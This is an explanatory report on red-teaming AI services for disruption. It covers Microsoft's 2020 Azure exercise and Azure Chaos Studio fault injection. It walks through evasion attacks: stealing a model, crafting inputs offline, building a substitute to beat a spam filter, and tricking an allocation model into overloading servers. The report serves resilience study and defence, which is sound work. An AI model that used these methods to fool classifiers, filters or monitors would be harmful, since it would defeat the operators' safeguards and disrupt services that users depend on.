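# Red-Teaming by AI Developers Against Service Disruption: What It Can and Cannot Show About Resilience

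## What service disruption, resilience and red-teaming mean

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission, as a real adversary would, to find out how well it holds up. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the name to American military simulations of the Cold War, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. Computer security professionals adopted the term, and AI developers took it from them. A red team is the group of people, or lately AI agents, authorised to attack. The blue team, the defenders, must detect the attack, respond to it and restore the system. Under the definition in NIST's *red team*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a red team should also demonstrate what works for the defenders.

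Many red teams look for ways to steal data or, when testing AI, to make a model produce something harmful. Some instead test whether an attacker could disrupt a service that people depend on. Microsoft, which runs the Azure cloud, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both published accounts of exercises relevant to this kind of disruption.

### Three ways to disrupt a service

An attacker can stop a service, slow it down, or leave it running and make its output wrong. Security people call the first two denial of service. NIST's definition, *denial of service (DoS)*, covers both blocked access and delays to time-critical operations, where the critical time can be milliseconds or hours depending on the service. A forty-second delay is an annoyance in a chatbot but a failure in a fraud check while a shopper waits to pay.

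Wrong output falls outside that definition. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classes most of it separately as an "integrity violation", meaning interference that makes a model perform contrary to its purpose. The standard method against a model already in use is an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it. For example, an attacker might learn how to alter malicious files so that a malware filter passes them. The filter would still run normally and process every file promptly, but it would be useless against that attacker. The boundary is blurry even in NIST's taxonomy, which counts some poisoning of training data as an attack on availability, although a poisoned model may keep answering at full speed.

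Service disruption, in the broad sense, is any loss of a service's usefulness to its users, who mostly don't care how their problem is classified. Azure's engineers similarly define an outage as any incident in which a service fails to meet its customers' expectations (Costleigh, 2021, *Advancing resiliency threat modeling for large distributed systems*).

Wrong output matters more for AI than for ordinary software because AI's failures are harder to notice. Ordinary software often crashes or returns an error when it breaks, but a language model with an underlying fault still returns fluent text. The same prompt can also legitimately produce different answers, so a simple comparison won't show that today's answer is worse than yesterday's.

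Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces weeks of complaints in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. One bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Users noticed the degradation, but Anthropic's evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic logged the episode on its public status page as *Model output quality* (2025). No attacker was involved, but if one had caused the same degradation, it would presumably also have taken weeks to trace.

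Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline in quality to three changes, the last of which the company reversed on 20 April. In the first, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, a programming tool, because long periods of thinking made the program look frozen. The change made it faster, but users complained that it had become less intelligent. Anyone measuring only response times would have counted the change as an improvement. A later change, an instruction to keep answers short, showed no problems in several weeks of internal testing, but one of the broader evaluations Anthropic ran afterwards showed a 3% drop.

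### Availability

Availability is the share of time in which a service works as promised. AWS's *Availability*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, has the usual way to estimate it:

Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average time a service runs normally before something breaks. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure until the service is back. In AWS's example, a service runs for 150 days between failures and takes an hour to repair, so it is up for 3,600 of every 3,601 hours, or 99.97% of the time.

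Engineers describe availability in "nines". Three nines means a service is available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 8.8 hours of downtime a year. Four nines (99.99%) allows about 53 minutes, and five nines (99.999%) allows about five minutes.

Availability depends only on the ratio of the two times in the formula, so halving the repair time raises it as much as doubling the time between failures. This is one reason to rehearse attacks that nobody expects to prevent. Because only the ratio counts, services with the same availability can also be very different in ways that would matter to a hospital. A service that goes down once a year for 8.8 hours and one that goes down every day for 86 seconds both have 99.9% availability.

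Services also depend on one another, which lowers availability. If a service needs two others to run, and each of the three is available 99.99% of the time by itself, the figures multiply to about 99.97%. Costleigh describes having to explain this to Azure teams who were content with one outage in two years. Dozens of other services in the same chain had also had just one each, and the customer had experienced all of them. Duplication raises availability. Two independent copies that are each available 99.9% of the time should both be down only 0.1% of 0.1% of the time, which gives 99.9999% availability. That result depends heavily on the copies being independent. If a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables both copies, takes them down for just 0.01% of the time, availability falls to slightly under 99.99%.

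The formula has weaknesses that matter for red-teaming. It comes from hardware, and distributed software fails for very different reasons, as AWS's *Distributed system availability* warns. It also treats a service as either up or down, but most failures affect only some users or functions, as AWS's *Measuring availability* points out. Operators can avoid this problem by dividing successful responses by valid requests instead of counting hours. But a monitor may well count any response without an error code as a success, and Anthropic's misrouted requests did get answers. MTBF is also an average over past failures, so a service that nobody has yet tried to bring down may have a very high MTBF, even though an attacker who finds a way to bring it down can do so again an hour after the repair.

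### The parts of resilience

Resilience is the ability to keep working under attack or failure, limit the damage and recover quickly. NIST's *cyber resiliency* officially defines it as the ability to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" such trouble. Ron Ross, who worked on NIST's guide to the subject, compared a resilient system to a house where a burglar who gets through the front door finds a vault or a safe in every room. In Nextgov's *NIST Updates Cyber Resiliency Guide to Account for Increasingly Sophisticated Threats* (2021), he adds that the system should continue to operate "even if it's not in a perfect state".

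For judging tests it is more useful to split resilience into resisting, containing, detecting and recovering, because each of these has its own measurement.

- Resisting means that the fault or attack causes no disruption at all. For accidents the measurement is MTBF. For attacks it is the share of attempts that fail, or the effort an attacker needs before one succeeds.
- Containing means that a disruption stays small. The measurement is the share of users or requests affected.
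- Detecting has the mean time to detection, which AWS's *Understanding availability* defines as the time from a failure to the start of repair work. AWS counts it as part of MTTR.
- Recovering takes up the rest of MTTR. Operators compare the total with a recovery time objective, the longest time they mean to allow for the service to return.

Anthropic's routing bug shows why a single number can't describe resilience. How well the bug was contained depends on whether one counts requests or users. At the peak, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests were still routed correctly, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. On Google's cloud platform, the bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Detection was poor. The bug appeared on 5 August, but Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late in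 the month, so most of the thirty days before the first fix on 4 September passed before it noticed that anything was wrong.

### Five kinds of test

People call almost any hostile-looking test "red-teaming", but passing one kind of test is only weak evidence that a system would pass another.

| Test | What people do | Question it answers | Part of resilience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penetration test | Authorised testers look for ways round the security features of an application, system or network | Can somebody get in, and how? | Resisting |
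| Red-team exercise | A red team pursues a goal as a real adversary would, often without warning the defenders | Would the defenders notice a determined attacker and deal with the attack? | All four, detecting above all |
| Load test | Engineers send more and more requests | How much demand can the service carry before it slows or stops? | Resisting |
| Fault injection | Engineers break a part on purpose, for instance by switching off a server | Does the rest keep working without this part? | Containing and recovering |
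| Tabletop exercise | Staff talk through an imagined incident and touch nothing | Do people know what could go wrong and what they would do? | Detecting and recovering, on paper |

People often confuse penetration tests with red-team exercises. Both involve authorised attackers who mimic real ones. The University at Albany (2019) defines a penetration test as a search for ways to circumvent security features, so it produces a list of weaknesses. A red-team exercise has to reflect real-world conditions, according to the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, and those conditions include defenders, known as the blue team. In NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the blue team works over a significant period and in a representative operational setting. Microsoft's documentation on simulated attacks says that its red teams attack live systems without the engineering or operations staff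 knowing in advance, and that this tests detection and response. A red-team exercise can therefore produce an encouraging result even when the attackers get in, if the blue team removes them quickly.

Load tests can miss weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. AWS's *Increasing MTBF* lists them among the routine checks before release, along with code reviews and regression tests. Routine checks tend to use typical traffic, but an attacker can choose the requests that take the most computation. In what NIST calls an energy-latency attack, the attacker needs only ordinary permission to send queries to the model.

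The "premortem" is the closest thing to a tabletop exercise in Microsoft's published practice. Costleigh describes asking engineers to imagine returning from a two-week holiday to hear that their service has had an outage, and to list the likely causes before anyone tells them the real one. The team then records what would trigger each cause, how it would hurt customers and how likely it is. The exercise takes few resources and can cover disasters that would be too risky to stage, but it can't reveal a failure that nobody in the room can imagine.

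None of the five necessarily includes a check that the output is still correct. A load tester who records only response times and error rates will not see a model giving worse answers under heavy load, so testers of an AI service have to add that check deliberately.

### Three meanings of "AI red-teaming"

"AI red-teaming" is a vaguer term than "red-teaming". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concedes that the term lacks a clear definition and offers a broad one that covers harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and "infrastructural threats". Participants at a workshop behind CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* agreed that no best practices exist yet. In practice, people use the term for three activities.

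One meaning of red-teaming is attacking an AI model with altered inputs or with prompts that get past its safety training. This includes trying to overload the model with requests that take a lot of computation. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticize most current work for focusing on the model and neglecting the wider system of software, users and surroundings.

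Another is attacking the systems around the model, such as its servers, user accounts, databases and filters. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which dates from 2018, does both. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products, which *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sorts into "models" and "systems". It warns that an attack on a bare model may not work against the finished product, and that testers who look only at the model will miss holes in everything else. Microsoft's 2020 exercise to disrupt an Azure service combined the two activities. Attacks that overload networks of AI agents also combine them, because they target both the models and the traffic between them. Microsoft's attacks on its own live cloud target surrounding systems, much of which is ordinary infrastructure with no model in it.

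Whether the same people should do both jobs is disputed. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that they should, because attackers target the weakest component, whether or not it is AI. They cite a review of 69 papers on conventional red-teaming, none of which recorded an attack on an AI component, and 99 on AI red-teaming, none of which recorded an attack on ordinary software. Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that the habits of cybersecurity would hold the newer field back. For service disruption, Sinha and colleagues' argument seems stronger, because a model that withstands every evasion attack is still useless while its servers are down. The opponents have a stronger case on repairs, because a small code change often fixes an ordinary software flaw, whereas many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known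 fix, as Sinha and colleagues themselves stress.

The remaining activity is using AI to attack something else, which tests either the model's skill or the target's defences. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes simulated attacks of this kind on a water treatment plant. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that tests of Claude's hacking ability reached real organisations' systems by mistake. Neither set of tests examined whether anyone could take Claude itself offline. A team's name doesn't reliably indicate which kind of testing it does. Anthropic says its Frontier Red Team studies what advanced AI models mean for national security, and the team's published work includes experiments with a robot dog and with a small shop that Claude ran in the company's office.

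Two Microsoft outages fit none of the three meanings because neither was a test. One began with a real attack and the other had no attacker, so they are useful for checking what the tests leave out.

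## Microsoft's 2020 exercise to disrupt an Azure service

In 2020 Microsoft attacked a machine-learning model inside one of its own Azure services, with the stated aim of disrupting the service. The main evidence is a short entry (AML.CS0010) in MITRE ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques and case studies involving AI systems. The entry identifies the attackers as the Microsoft AI Red Team and the target only as an "Internal Microsoft Azure Service". It dates the exercise only by year and cites no references.

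The entry dates from the catalogue's launch in October 2020, when Microsoft and MITRE released it as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. According to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), the two organisations had vetted the attacks in it as effective against production systems. *Case Studies Page*, a mirror of the original catalogue, preserves an early version of the entry, which credits the Azure Red Team and the Azure Trustworthy ML team.

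Hyrum Anderson, who helped lead the second group, described an early engagement of this kind in *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect* (2021), an episode of Microsoft's podcast Security Unlocked. Anderson told the Azure red team what a machine-learning model would look like, and they found some. He then worked out how to break the model, and they completed the operation. He didn't say which engagement this was, only that Microsoft had disclosed parts of it.

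### The eight steps

MITRE ATLAS divides the exercise into eight steps:

1. The team gathered information about the model it meant to attack.
2. It used a valid account to get into the network.
3. It found the file containing the model, along with the training data it needed.
4. It copied the model and data out by "traditional means", presumably ordinary data theft.
5. Working offline with the stolen copy, it crafted altered inputs that the model would misjudge.
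6. It reached the live model through an exposed API, an interface that lets other programs send requests.
7. It submitted the altered inputs to check that they also worked on the production system.
8. It replayed them in an online evasion attack and "accomplished their goals".

The first four steps are mostly a conventional break-in, and their benefit comes at the fifth. With its own copy of the model, the team could try as many inputs as it liked without the failures appearing in the service's logs. Microsoft made a similar point when it launched the catalogue, saying that attackers who steal a model often do so to evade it later.

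The seventh step is there because an attack that works on the model alone can fail against the finished product. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that other components of a deployed system may transform an input before it reaches the model, or divert it so that it never gets there.

The early version of the entry includes neither this check nor the copying of files out of the network, so the eight-step account is later and fuller.

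### How an evasion attack works

A model takes an input *x* and returns an output *f*(*x*). Engineers measure the model's error with a loss function *L*, which is small when the output is close to the correct answer *y* and large when it is far off. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

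maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, and ε is the largest size the attacker allows. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could swap the input for a completely different one. With images, the limit usually keeps the change too small for a person to see. With malware, the constraint is instead that the altered file must still do its damage.

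Suppose a spam filter blocks any message that scores above zero. The score is 2*a* − *b*, where *a* measures suspicious wording and *b* measures ordinary wording. A message with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 scores 1, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer can change each quantity by up to 0.4, they can lower *a* to 0.6 and raise *b* to 1.4. The score is then 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2, and the message gets through.

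The direction of the change matters as much as its size. The other three ways of moving both quantities by 0.4 give scores of 0.6, 1.4 and 2.2, all of which the filter blocks. Stealing the model file lets a spammer read the weights (2 and −1) and know immediately which way to move each quantity. Researchers call an attack with full knowledge of the model "white-box".

A neural network has too many weights for anyone to find the most damaging change to an input by inspecting them, but a computer can calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a slight change in each part of the input. The attacker changes the input slightly in the most damaging direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Many tiny changes can have a large combined effect. If a model multiplies each of 1,000 numbers by 1 or −1 and adds the results, moving every number by 0.001 in the right direction shifts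 the score by 1.

Attackers who can't get the model file can sometimes build a substitute. In Security Unlocked's *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, Will Pearce, who later led the red team in Anderson's group, described doing this to a commercial spam filter that put its scores in email headers. Pearce and a colleague sent it a large collection of Enron emails, recorded the scores and trained their own model to imitate the filter, which showed them which words it favoured. MITRE ATLAS, which identifies the filter as ProofPoint's, gives "calculation" and "asset" as examples of words that helped a message and "unsub" as one that hurt it.

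### What "disruption" meant

None of the eight steps involves a flood of traffic. MITRE ATLAS classifies the last step as evading a model. Its separate category for denial of service covers cases such as MathGPT, a mathematics application that hung when a user's prompt made it run an endless program. Going by the exercise's entry alone, the Azure service kept running and its model gave wrong results. That is service disruption in the broad sense, but it is an integrity violation rather than an outage.

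A model's wrong results can still cause an outage if they control something important enough. Anderson described an exercise based on this risk at a security conference in February 2021, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*. The target was an internal model that assigned a physical computer to each new virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares hardware with others. The red team started with valid credentials and found that anyone could read the training data. It used the data to build what Anderson called a "poor man's" replica of the model, then searched offline for requests that would make the model put too much work on one computer. Finally, it logged in through a different account and requested those resources.

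The attack exploits oversubscription, the practice of promising customers more capacity than a computer has because they rarely all use their full share at once. For example, a computer with 64 processor cores might host ten virtual machines that are each entitled to eight cores but typically use five. Usual demand is therefore 50 cores, which the computer can supply. If an attacker owns five of the virtual machines and uses all eight cores on each, demand rises to 65 cores and all ten virtual machines slow down. The attacker has sent only a handful of valid requests, so a defence that looks for unusual volumes of traffic would not detect the attack.

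The exercise Anderson described was probably the one in MITRE ATLAS. Both involved an internal Microsoft service, a valid account, offline preparation and an attempt at disruption. But no public source confirms the match, and in ATLAS the team stole the model file, while Anderson described a replica.

It is also unclear whether the exercise interrupted anyone's work. Dark Reading's summary says the team found requests that "resulted in a denial-of-service", but according to the article, the team found them in the offline replica, and Anderson spoke of what the overloaded computer would do to its other users.

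The mechanism is plausible in any case. Sayadi, Khasawneh and Homayoun report using evasion attacks on the systems that allocate cloud resources to place an attacker's virtual machine on the same computer as a victim's. They studied this as a way to steal information through the shared hardware, but an attacker who wanted to starve a particular victim of computing power would also need to be on the same computer.

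### The edge AI exercise

MITRE ATLAS has a companion case, AML.CS0011, dated February 2020. The Azure Red Team attacked a new Microsoft product for running AI "at the edge", on devices close to where the data originates rather than in a distant data centre. This time the team used the publicly available base model, without breaking into a network or stealing anything. It sent the model queries and studied the answers, then built an automated system that kept altering an image, in ways a person wouldn't notice, until the model misclassified it. The target model also misclassified the altered image.

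The two cases call for different defences. Keeping the model file and training data private would have blocked the recorded route into the Azure service. It would have done little for the edge product, because the team could practise on a public model. Limiting queries to the product wouldn't have helped much either if most of the searching happened on the public model. An automated program can also try thousands of variations, continuing long after a human tester would give up.

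The edge entry is no more informative about consequences. A misclassified image could be harmless or stop a production line, depending on what the customer has connected to the model.

### What the record leaves out

The Azure entry doesn't name the service or explain what its model was used to decide. It doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate what share failed. It also omits the effect on users, whether defenders detected the intrusion or the evasion, how long recovery took, and whether Microsoft repaired the weakness. AVID's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* (2023), a copy of the entry in another public database, adds only labels such as "Information Leak" and "Adversarial Example".

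The entry shows only that, in 2020, a skilled team with a valid account and a stolen copy of a model found inputs that made the production version of that model give wrong results. The service therefore failed to resist at least one attack, but there is no evidence either way about the other three parts of resilience, which are containing, detecting and recovering from an attack. The entry also doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same, because it omits how the team got its account. In the exercise Anderson described, his team assumed that attackers would get credentials through phishing or a reused password. That assumption is reasonable, but it means the exercise didn't test how hard it is to get credentials.

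The exercise may also be unrealistic, because an attacker who can already move around a company's network and copy its files may have simpler ways to cause trouble than solving an optimisation problem. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly guess, and that red teams attacking machine-learning systems often exploit gaps that have nothing to do with the model. Anderson co-wrote the paper, so this is partly a practitioner's criticism of his own field. They also argue that defenders only need to make an attack more expensive than the alternatives, and that in 2022 the engineering behind a good evasion tool was expensive. This economic argument gets weaker as AI makes such engineering cheaper. An evasion attack can also be much harder to notice than a server being switched off, which would appeal to an attacker who wants the disruption to last.

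The practical disagreement is over how much effort to put into the model itself. A *robust* model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs, but training for robustness can take extra computing time and reduce accuracy. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that many threats don't justify these drawbacks, because attacks are unlikely or ordinary security measures work better, although some cases do require a robust model. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) likewise concluded from a Microsoft engagement that access control and permissions still mattered most.

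The Azure case fits that view well, since half of its steps come before anyone alters an input, but the edge case fits it less well. For the resource-allocation model, Anderson recommended protecting the data and the model and adding a sanity check that the model isn't overloading any computer. The check seems especially valuable because it would limit the damage from a bad decision, whether an attacker or an ordinary error caused it.

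### Counterfit

The catalogue entries described the attacks but gave other companies no easy way to try them. In a Microsoft survey of 28 organisations, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. In May 2021 Microsoft released Counterfit, a free command-line program for attacking AI models. It had begun as a set of scripts, each written for a particular model. Pearce told Security Unlocked that writing a new script for every attack wasn't scalable, and that he built the tool because he needed it himself.

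Counterfit gave existing libraries of attack algorithms a common interface, so a tester could run the same attack against many models. Microsoft used it to replay techniques from the catalogue against its own production AI services, and was trying it on models still in development. A team could scan a model, fix what it found and scan again, much as companies already did for ordinary software flaws. Counterfit also recorded attacks, which Pearce considered useful because many machine-learning systems kept no security logs, which would make an evasion attack hard to detect even afterwards.

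One test Pearce described targeted expense fraud. A claimant could alter a digit on a receipt to turn a $20 expense into $30 and keep the difference. Many systems that process these claims send one to a person only when the model's confidence falls below a threshold such as 90%, so no one checks a wrong answer with a confidence above that threshold.

The first release covered evasion attacks on images, text and tabular data. By December 2021 Microsoft had added methods for stealing models and for extracting information about their training data, according to its *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021). In the same announcement, Microsoft warned that relying too heavily on academic attacks against models oversimplified the problem, and it provided a framework that also covered backup, recovery and contingency planning.

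Counterfit could find weaknesses but not repair them. When the podcast's host asked how it would help stop model theft, Pearce laughed and said that it didn't. On the same podcast a week later, Anderson called the question of what it would mean to patch an AI model "gnarly". A clean scan showed only that the chosen attack algorithms had failed with the chosen settings.

The tool was soon outdated. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* that the team's tools, processes and list of known failures stopped working when it got early access to GPT-4 in 2022. The team had to rethink who the attackers were and what harm they could do. Microsoft later released PyRIT, a separate toolkit for generative AI. Schneier (2025), in *On Generative AI Security*, lists the lessons the team has since published, the second of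 which is that breaking an AI system does not require computing gradients.

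## How Microsoft attacks and breaks its own live cloud

Besides testing AI models, Microsoft employs full-time red teams to attack the live systems of Azure and Microsoft 365, its online office software, and blue teams to defend them. Its engineers also rehearse recovery from large failures, and it offers customers Azure Chaos Studio, a tool for deliberately breaking parts of their own applications, which is called fault injection. The red team can try any route an attacker might think of, but it has to stop before it takes a service down. Fault injection does cause failures, but only ones that somebody chose in advance.

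### The red and blue teams

Microsoft (2014) announced a white paper on its red-teaming in November 2014, when the practice was already several years old. The premise was "assume breach", which means planning and testing as though an attacker were already inside. When the company updated the paper, *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper* (Shinder, 2016) suggested that other organisations consider shifting resources from preventing attacks to detecting and responding to them. Microsoft's *Red vs. Blue*, a feature on the Office 365 teams from about the same time, says the idea came from noticing that many organisations had been broken into without knowing it, often for several months.

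John Walton, then a security manager for Office 365, described the early days of this work at a Sydney conference, according to iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure*. His group had been spending most of its money on prevention. It began with tabletop exercises with staff from across the business, then moved on to live attacks.

The red team starts an exercise by choosing a target, then works backwards to find a way in. Craig Nelson, who leads the Microsoft Red Team, explains in The BlueHat Podcast's *Craig Nelson on Simulating Attacks with Microsoft's Red Team* (2024) that the team does this with a "security graph" it builds of Azure. The graph shows how an attacker who controls one part of the cloud could move to another, which helps the team find the parts that would give the most leverage. The way in might be a stolen password or a phishing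 email to someone who operates the service. Once inside, the team gains more privileges, spreads, and hides the traces of its activity.

The blue team looks for the intruders in logs. The Office 365 defenders in *Red vs. Blue* collected data from hundreds of thousands of machines, built a statistical model of how their accounts and servers normally behaved, and investigated whatever didn't fit. Because they get no warning of exercises, they treat every intrusion as real until they can attribute it to the red team. They have to work out how far the intruder has got, alert the engineers responsible, and plan and carry out an eviction.

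Afterwards, the two teams tell each other everything. Walton's first priority was to compare the red team's list of what it had attacked with the blue team's list of what it had found, and fix the gaps. Microsoft's *Explore attack simulation and penetration testing* describes a procedure in which the red team retests each vulnerability in the next simulation. An automated tool also repeats small, predefined attacks in selected environments, so the defenders can regularly check their alarms against known signals.

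Nelson recounted one operation, code-named "Crashers", in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *The Art and Science of Microsoft's Red Team* (2025). Many years ago, the team needed to get into a particular Microsoft building. It took over the security cameras, bought the same model of biometric reader as the building's, and prepared data to inject into the entry system so that the reader would accept a team member. The injected data caused an error on the guard's screen, but the guard assumed the software was faulty and let her in through an emergency side door. A few hours later, engineers looked into the error and worked out that there had been an intruder.

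The team got inside because its technical attack failed, a sequence it's hard to imagine anyone writing into a test plan. Nelson didn't say what the team was after inside, but he said the operation led Microsoft to change its physical security and how it isolates the systems behind it.

### What the teams measure

*Red vs. Blue* describes measuring how long the attackers take to compromise their first asset and how long they take to reach "full compromise", for example by gaining the privileges of a domain administrator, who controls the accounts and computers on a network. Walton's group called its average time "mean time to pwnage", after hackers' slang for taking control of something. The defenders try to reduce their mean times to detection and recovery. Walton also checked how long they took to contain the breach and to identify how the attackers had got in. He considered a recovery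 time of months or years a failure and wanted recovery to take hours, or days at most.

The attackers' and defenders' times are more informative when compared. Suppose the red team becomes a domain administrator after six hours and the blue team evicts it after thirty. A real attacker would have had 24 hours as an administrator to disrupt the service. If the blue team had evicted the red team after five hours, a real attacker would not have had that opportunity, even though the red team got in just as easily.

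The averages can mislead, however. Walton said that if the blue team hasn't caught the attackers within a set period, the attackers deliberately trigger a response. Suppose that period is 30 days, and the blue team detects the attackers after two days in one exercise, after four days in another, and not at all in a third. Leaving out the third exercise gives a mean time to detection of three days. Counting it as 30 days gives a mean of 12, which is still too low because the intruders could have stayed undetected for an unknown time beyond day 30. A summary should also give the share of intrusions that the defenders missed.

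"Recovery" also has a narrower meaning in these exercises than it does for an outage. The blue team has recovered when it has removed the attackers and repaired what they changed. It can do that on a service that never stopped working, so a fast recovery doesn't show that Microsoft could restart a stopped service within its recovery time objective. None of these accounts gives any times, so outsiders can't tell how well either team does.

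### The rule against downtime

Microsoft's rules bar the red team from deliberately causing downtime, and according to *Red vs. Blue* the team never interrupts the service. It doesn't target customers' data either. Microsoft's training material puts the restriction more loosely, saying that the team designs realistic attacks "without adversely affecting our customers". That wording might allow the team to switch off a spare server if no customer were affected, but not to take down a service that people are using. Microsoft's current rules also put each customer's tenant, its separate area of the shared cloud, off limits.

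A red team can therefore show that an attacker could cause a disruption, but it can't observe the disruption itself. Suppose it gains control of an account that can switch off the load balancers, which distribute incoming requests among servers. It can prove this by showing the account's permissions or by making a harmless change, and then it has to stop. Microsoft then knows that an attacker could have switched them off, but not whether a backup would have taken over, whether the remaining servers would have failed under the extra load, or whether engineers could still have logged in to the tools they would need for the repair. Staff can predict the answers from diagrams, but the diagrams often don't show the mistakes that turn a small failure into a long outage.

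The team's usual goals may also draw its attention away from disruption. Walton said that his attackers were after "the secrets", and Nelson compares his team to bank robbers who have to get into the vault and escape unseen. The team concentrates on state-backed attackers, partly because of two recent intrusions at Microsoft by the groups Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard. Someone who wants to cause an outage doesn't need to steal anything and has less need to escape unnoticed. Many attack routes serve both purposes, since a domain administrator can usually break systems as well as read their data. But a team that practises theft could overlook a system that holds no secrets and that everything else depends on.

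Separately, to stop customers from disrupting their neighbours, Microsoft monitors the boundaries between tenants for "resource starvation" and automatically throttles inappropriate use. In the attack Hyrum Anderson described, the red team tricked a model into overloading one computer. It is unclear whether throttling would have stopped this attack, because each of the red team's virtual machines used only the capacity that Azure had promised it.

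### What Microsoft lets customers test

Customers and independent researchers face tighter limits than the red team does. Microsoft forbids them from doing any denial-of-service testing, including flooding its servers to see how resilient they are, but encourages them to simulate heavy traffic on their own applications. An older version of the rules, Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement*, specified that this should be traffic a customer would expect in the normal course of business, and warned that Microsoft wouldn't switch off its automated defences for anyone's test.

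The ban has one exception, which lets customers hire a Microsoft-approved company to simulate a flood of hostile traffic and test whether their application would survive it.

The rules make sense for a shared cloud, where an attack on one application can slow down others, but they leave some questions that only Microsoft can investigate. The rules cover its AI services and encourage outsiders to try to get past a model's restrictions, but an outsider who tried to exhaust one of those services with prompts that require heavy computation would presumably break the ban on denial-of-service testing. The rules also prohibit extracting model weights and training data, and using other people's credentials, so no outside researcher could legitimately repeat the 2020 exercise to check whether Microsoft had fixed the problem.

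### Deciding what to break

Deliberately breaking a service is only useful if someone has a good list of faults to try. Azure's list comes partly from the resilience threat modelling that Costleigh describes. The process begins with premortems, in which engineers imagine an outage and guess its cause. The organisers based their first questionnaire on past outages and tried it on a few very different services before expanding.

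Each team turns its list of risks into a "risk threat model" by adding a plan for each one. The team must specify what data would reveal that the risk had occurred, what would protect customers if it happened before the permanent repair was ready, and whether and when anyone has tested that mitigation. The teams also list the protections they have decided against because of cost or complexity. This list seems unusually useful because it records gaps that the engineers already know about.

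Azure then puts all the risks in one central repository, tagged by category, such as single points of failure or badly configured throttling. Azure has hundreds of services, each with a team of five to fifty engineers, and a risk in one service often existed in others that had never recorded it. An unfinished repair in one service can also be a risk to every service that depends on it. Costleigh's group concluded that a premortem should cover all the services behind a customer's task, not just those that one team is responsible for.

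Microsoft tests some of the assumptions in its threat models by running recovery drills on its own services. The drills run from detection to recovery, and the usual on-call engineers respond as if the event were real. They also include moving stand-ins for customers' virtual machines to another region. Microsoft has published much more about the tests it recommends to customers, so those tests illustrate the method better.

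### Losing a zone on purpose

Azure Chaos Studio has been generally available since November 2023, according to Ashton, a manager on the team that makes it. One of its standard experiments is the loss of an availability zone. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network, and most large Azure regions have three. Customers spread an application across zones so that it can survive the loss of any one.

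The experiment starts with a written prediction. In Microsoft's example, an application runs on a group of identical virtual machines in several zones. The team predicts that if one zone shuts down, Azure will detect the missing machines and start replacements in the remaining zones, maintaining capacity and performance. Writing this down beforehand makes it harder for the team to decide afterwards that whatever happened was acceptable.

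The prediction depends on spare capacity. Suppose there are twelve machines, four in each of three zones, all running at 60% of capacity. If one zone fails, the remaining eight machines have to do the work of twelve, so each rises to 90%. If they had been running at 70%, each would need to reach 105%, and they would slow down or fail while the replacements were still starting. With *n* equal zones, an application can keep running after losing one only if its normal load is at most (*n* − 1)/*n* of capacity, which is about 67% for three zones. A test on a quiet copy of the application, with its machines at 20%, would succeed whether or not the live application had enough spare capacity. Fault injection is therefore much more informative when engineers combine it with a load test.

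The engineers also need a stop condition, a measurement at which they will abandon the experiment, such as 2% of customers' requests failing. Amazon's equivalent tool can end an experiment automatically when an alarm goes off, although users can also choose to have no stop condition. Microsoft's *Run and manage an experiment in Azure Chaos Studio* explains how to stop an experiment by hand. Pluralsight, a training company, compared the two tools and found that Azure users could build an automatic stop from separate alerting and automation services, but that it was less tightly integrated than Amazon's.

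Automatic stops can be delayed. The Amazon alarm in Pluralsight's example checks every five minutes by default, which is about as much downtime as 99.999% availability allows in a year. Stopping the fault also doesn't undo all its effects. For example, a database that has switched to its backup has to be switched back separately.

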